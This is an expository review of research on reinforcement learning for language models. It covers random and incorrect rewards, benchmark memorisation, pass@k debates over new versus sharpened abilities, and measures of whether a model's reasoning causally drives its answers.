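Once a run has enough reward to learn from, the model's accuracy usually rises, but the rise alone doesn't show what the model has learned. It may be able to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It may also have recalled answers from its pretraining data or recovered from a bad prompt template. These explanations are hardest to tell apart when the model already knows the task well.

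### Good and bad rewards on two kinds of task

By mid-2025, several groups had reported that reinforcement learning could work with random rewards, with a single training problem, or with only the model's wrong answers. Most of these results came from Qwen models doing mathematics. Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether they depend on model-task alignment, meaning how well a model can already do a task, which they measured by pass@k. (The term has nothing to do with human values.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, either on mathematics problems or on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated logic puzzle. They compared four rewards:

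- correct, which pays for the right answer
- random, which pays by chance, whatever the response
- incorrect, which pays for matching a particular wrong answer
- format, which pays for following the answer format, right or wrong

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
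| Correct | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| Format | 55.3 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 0.8 |

Qwen's mathematics score rose by 30.2 points with correct rewards and by 16.7 with random ones, more than half as much. This makes Qwen's mathematics score a poor test of a new training method. A method with a useless reward could still add 15 points, and a researcher who didn't also train with random rewards for comparison would attribute the gain to the method.

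On the puzzles, both models started with almost no correct answers but still improved greatly when trained with correct rewards. None of the bad rewards helped nearly as much. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy to 10.2%. This is hard to explain, because random rewards contain no information about logic and the format reward changed nothing.

A 1.5% test score also makes the start look colder than it was. The training puzzles came from an easier version of SynLogic, and some types were easier than others. Qwen solved one word-sorting puzzle on 5 of 16 attempts, for example, and a bracket-matching puzzle on 1 of 16. Still, few groups were mixed early in training, so the training program sampled a second batch when necessary and repeated the usable groups to fill the update.

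Haoze Wu and colleagues also trained on one puzzle at a time. Training for 300 steps on a puzzle that Qwen never solved changed almost nothing, as one would expect when every attempt in a group fails and the group provides no learning signal. When trained on the word-sorting or the bracket puzzle, both models soon solved it reliably and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

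In mathematics, by contrast, Qwen scored 65.2% on MATH500 after training on a single question, which asked how many divisors 9240 and 13860 have in common. That is close to the 71.0% it reached with the full training set. One question about divisors can't teach a model algebra and geometry, so Qwen must already have had most of that ability.

Training only on wrong answers showed the same contrast. It took Qwen to 68.7% on MATH500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic, where training only on correct answers reached 24.8%. When a model already puts much of its probability on good solutions, penalizing a mistake tends to make those solutions more likely, but on an unfamiliar puzzle most of the alternatives are also wrong.

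### A base model against an instruction-tuned one

Qwen2.5-7B is a base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not separate familiarity with mathematics from familiarity with answering in a requested format. A base model can gain from almost any training that gets it to answer in the expected way. The format reward alone raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 14.5 points, nearly as much as the random reward did. Llama had less to gain from learning the format.

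In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its instruction-tuned version and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random and incorrect rewards. The base Qwen model improved noticeably, while the instruction-tuned one gained very little. Much of the base model's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already had without a template, so part of what looks like robustness to bad rewards is recovery that only a base model needs. Bad rewards eventually made Llama worse but not the instruction-tuned Qwen, so some difference between the families remains.

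The starting score also doesn't reliably predict whether bad rewards will help. Before training, Qwen scored 45.2% on BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, higher than its 40.8% on MATH500. Yet training on SynLogic with random rewards lowered its BBH score to 32.7%. Haoze Wu and colleagues classify BBH as a task with weak alignment, which may be reasonable at larger values of k, but a developer who looked only at single attempts would have predicted the opposite.

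### How a random reward can raise a score

In theory, a random reward should teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in rewards, describe the usable signal as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a program flips 40% of its rewards at random, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The signal is a fifth of its normal strength but still points in the right direction. In one experiment in the survey, when rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

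A coin toss rewards half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is 0. Even so, the survey reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Both figures come from the same series of experiments by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding only a box helped.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the competing explanations. One is a side effect of the training algorithm. GRPO programs usually cap how far one batch can raise a token's probability, for example at 1.2 times its old value. A token that starts at 5% reaches the cap at 6%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The cap therefore holds back only unlikely tokens, so random updates can end up strengthening whatever the model already tends to write, which raises accuracy if that is usually a good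 solution.

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test problems. A third group attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, because in its own runs random rewards didn't help consistently and sometimes hurt performance. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the question open.

### Memorised test problems

Mingqi Wu and colleagues looked for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each test problem and letting them continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model reproduced the rest word for word.

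| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its training data can't have included the last two tests. The drop to zero on just those tests is strong evidence that the data did include the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, even though the missing text often contained the question.

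The researchers then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length, which no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly destroyed the model's ability. The researchers concluded that bad rewards had worked on MATH500 by helping the model retrieve what it had memorised.

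But the result doesn't exclude the other account. Qwen's accuracy fell with every added calculation step, so long expressions may have been an unfamiliar task. A better test needs a task that a model can do well but can't have memorised.

Haoze Wu and colleagues found two candidates, the Operation and Counterfactual sections of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning questions designed to depend as little as possible on outside knowledge. Qwen and Llama both had a high pass@k on these sections, and neither could complete any of the truncated questions. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent after training on SynLogic.

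| Reward | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, Counterfactual | Llama, Operation | Llama, Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 17.2 | 60.4 | 86.4 |
| Correct | 82.4 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 88.8 |
| Random | 53.6 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 87.2 |
| Incorrect | 60.8 | 12.8 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
| Format | 37.2 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 85.6 |

On Operation, every bad reward helped both models, so memorisation isn't necessary for a bad reward to help. On Counterfactual, random rewards helped Qwen, incorrect ones hurt both models, and Llama started too high to improve much.

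The evidence from Llama is also less secure than it looks. All the scores are multiples of 0.4, which fits a test of 250 questions. On a test that small, a gain of 8.8 points is only about twice the standard error. And because the models had trained on different puzzles, some of the gain on Operation may reflect better general answering habits.

The reply therefore weakens the claim that contamination explains everything, but contamination may still have mattered on MATH500. Qwen had clearly seen many of those problems, and memorisation, recovery of format and real skill could all have contributed to its gain.

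### More mathematics for Llama

Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the two families differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues instead gave a small Llama base model extra pretraining on mathematical text, then compared its gains from reinforcement learning with those of the original model. The extra pretraining increased both the model's gains and its final performance.

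This is better evidence that pretraining matters than any comparison between model families. It doesn't show which part of the extra text helped, and text full of mathematics problems may include some that resemble those in the test.

The Llama model that rose from 0.14% to 20.7% was one of these, so a model can score near zero at first even when pretraining has prepared it to learn.

### More frequent solutions or new ones

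If a familiar task improves so easily, reinforcement learning may mostly be making existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do only this. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

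They also followed one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are for 821 competition-style problems that the model didn't train on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy more than doubled, while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. Both measures moved the same way on the training problems.

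Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they respond to different problems. Suppose training raises the chance that a single sample is correct from 30% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to 0.1% on another. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But pass@256 on the second problem falls from 99% to 23%, so the average falls from almost 100% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it does so much less often.

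The lists of solved problems show the same narrowing. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

With this many samples, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 uniformly random guesses would hit a given answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the correct responses to problems it rarely solved. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six AIME problems they could judge and for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program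 that passes every test.

Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model also rests on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had no higher perplexity than the base model's own more typical responses. This is weaker evidence because it covers only two problems and an average can hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains a step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

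Demonstrations, which don't depend on what the student can already sample, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the base model at every k tested.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The replies look for problems that a model never solves before training and test whether it solves them afterwards.

| Study | Failed attempts before training | Result after training | What the training added |
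|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 128 on each problem | Solved the whole family | Partial credit at first |
| Wang and colleagues | 128 on each problem | 22.6% of the problems succeed at least one time in eight | Practice on single steps |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 on each problem | 226 of 538 solved at least once in 256 | A curriculum and a few worked solutions |

The second study, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers the clearest mechanism. The researchers invented four small algebraic systems. In one, FWD(ad) means a move forward by a distance written in base 7 with letters for digits, and the model has to combine two moves into one. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on single operations only, and tested them on problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

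As in long agent tasks, the chance of solving a whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model with 30% accuracy per step solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), while a model with 70% accuracy solves it 17% of the time (0.7^5). Reinforcement learning can produce this improvement by training only on single steps, where successes are common. In the experiment, the average success rate on problems that became solvable reached about 60%, and the correlation between the product of the step accuracies and accuracy on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

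Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. At p = 0.24%, a model fails all 128 attempts 73% of the time, so Wang and colleagues would usually call the problem unsolvable. With 1,024 attempts, the model would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and by the measure of Yue and colleagues it could solve the problem all along. The two papers can therefore agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it gained a new ability. With only ten attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is 2% at p = 0.24% and 84% at p = 17%.

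In this experiment, the average reward was near zero even on single operations and then rose sharply, so the models may also have been learning the unusual notation or the answer format, which would help on every longer problem. The gains were uneven too. Llama and Gemma became clearly worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly kept its skills.

The other two replies changed the training more, so their successes don't show what an ordinary run can do. Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving boxes. Trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately, though less well as the difficulty rose. They did worst when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

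Cai and colleagues added a teacher's solutions, which even Yue and colleagues expect to extend a model's abilities. Their results for ordinary reinforcement learning are more relevant to the dispute because they differed greatly between models. Pass@256 fell by half a point on average, but over three mathematics tests it rose by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

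A loss of coverage is therefore not inevitable. But Qwen3-8B started with a single-attempt score of 20.3% on MATH500, which is oddly low for that model. If many of its early responses were unfinished or unreadable, some of its gain came from fixing those faults.

Two further replies dispute the conclusion. ProRL, which Sun and colleagues cite as the main optimistic result of 2025, trained for much longer than usual and reported gains on puzzles that the base model did badly on. Wen and colleagues (2025), whom Cai and colleagues cite, scored the reasoning as well as the answer and found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. Scoring the reasoning matters most on mathematics tests with short answers, where a model given many attempts can guess the right answer.

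The evidence fits a narrower version of the original claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, though long training can make some of them rarer. Reinforcement learning can also make long problems solvable in practice by improving how well the model does the individual steps, if the model succeeds at those steps often enough on the training data.

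### Correct answers that do not depend on the reasoning

All of these measures except the last count correct answers, and a model can improve its answers without making better use of its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks, including geometry, small puzzles and operations on tables of numbers. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. They chose tasks on which it scored neither close to zero nor close to perfect, so these were warm starts.

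Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the model's reasoning off after k tokens and forces an answer. If p_k is the probability that the model then gives its original final answer, and p_T is the probability after the full reasoning, then

causal importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives 84 a probability of 0.9 after reasoning about the pencil question. If the probability was only 0.1 at some earlier point, D at that point is 0.53 bits. If it was already 0.88, D is less than 0.001, and the reasoning after that point made almost no difference.

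The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. This test can penalize brief reasoning merely because it refers to numbers in the question without copying them.

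Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before its reasoning began. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To test whether the reasoning was unnecessary, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. Compared with the model that reasoned, this one was on average about 5 points more accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but about 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. So a prompt that asks for reasoning can create a warm start, and training can then improve the answers while the reasoning becomes unnecessary.

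The reasoning a model starts with affects how it reasons after training. Across tasks, causal importance before training correlated with causal importance afterwards (0.40), and the correlation was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). An outcome reward can't directly correct a bad starting point, because it gives the same reward for a right answer whether or not the model used its reasoning to reach it.

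A small supervised warm-up helped on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the warm-up. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the warm-up and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples.

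Adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning more important and easier to follow, with about the same final accuracy and without demonstrations. It did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because rewarding clearer reasoning gives the model no new information about how to solve them.
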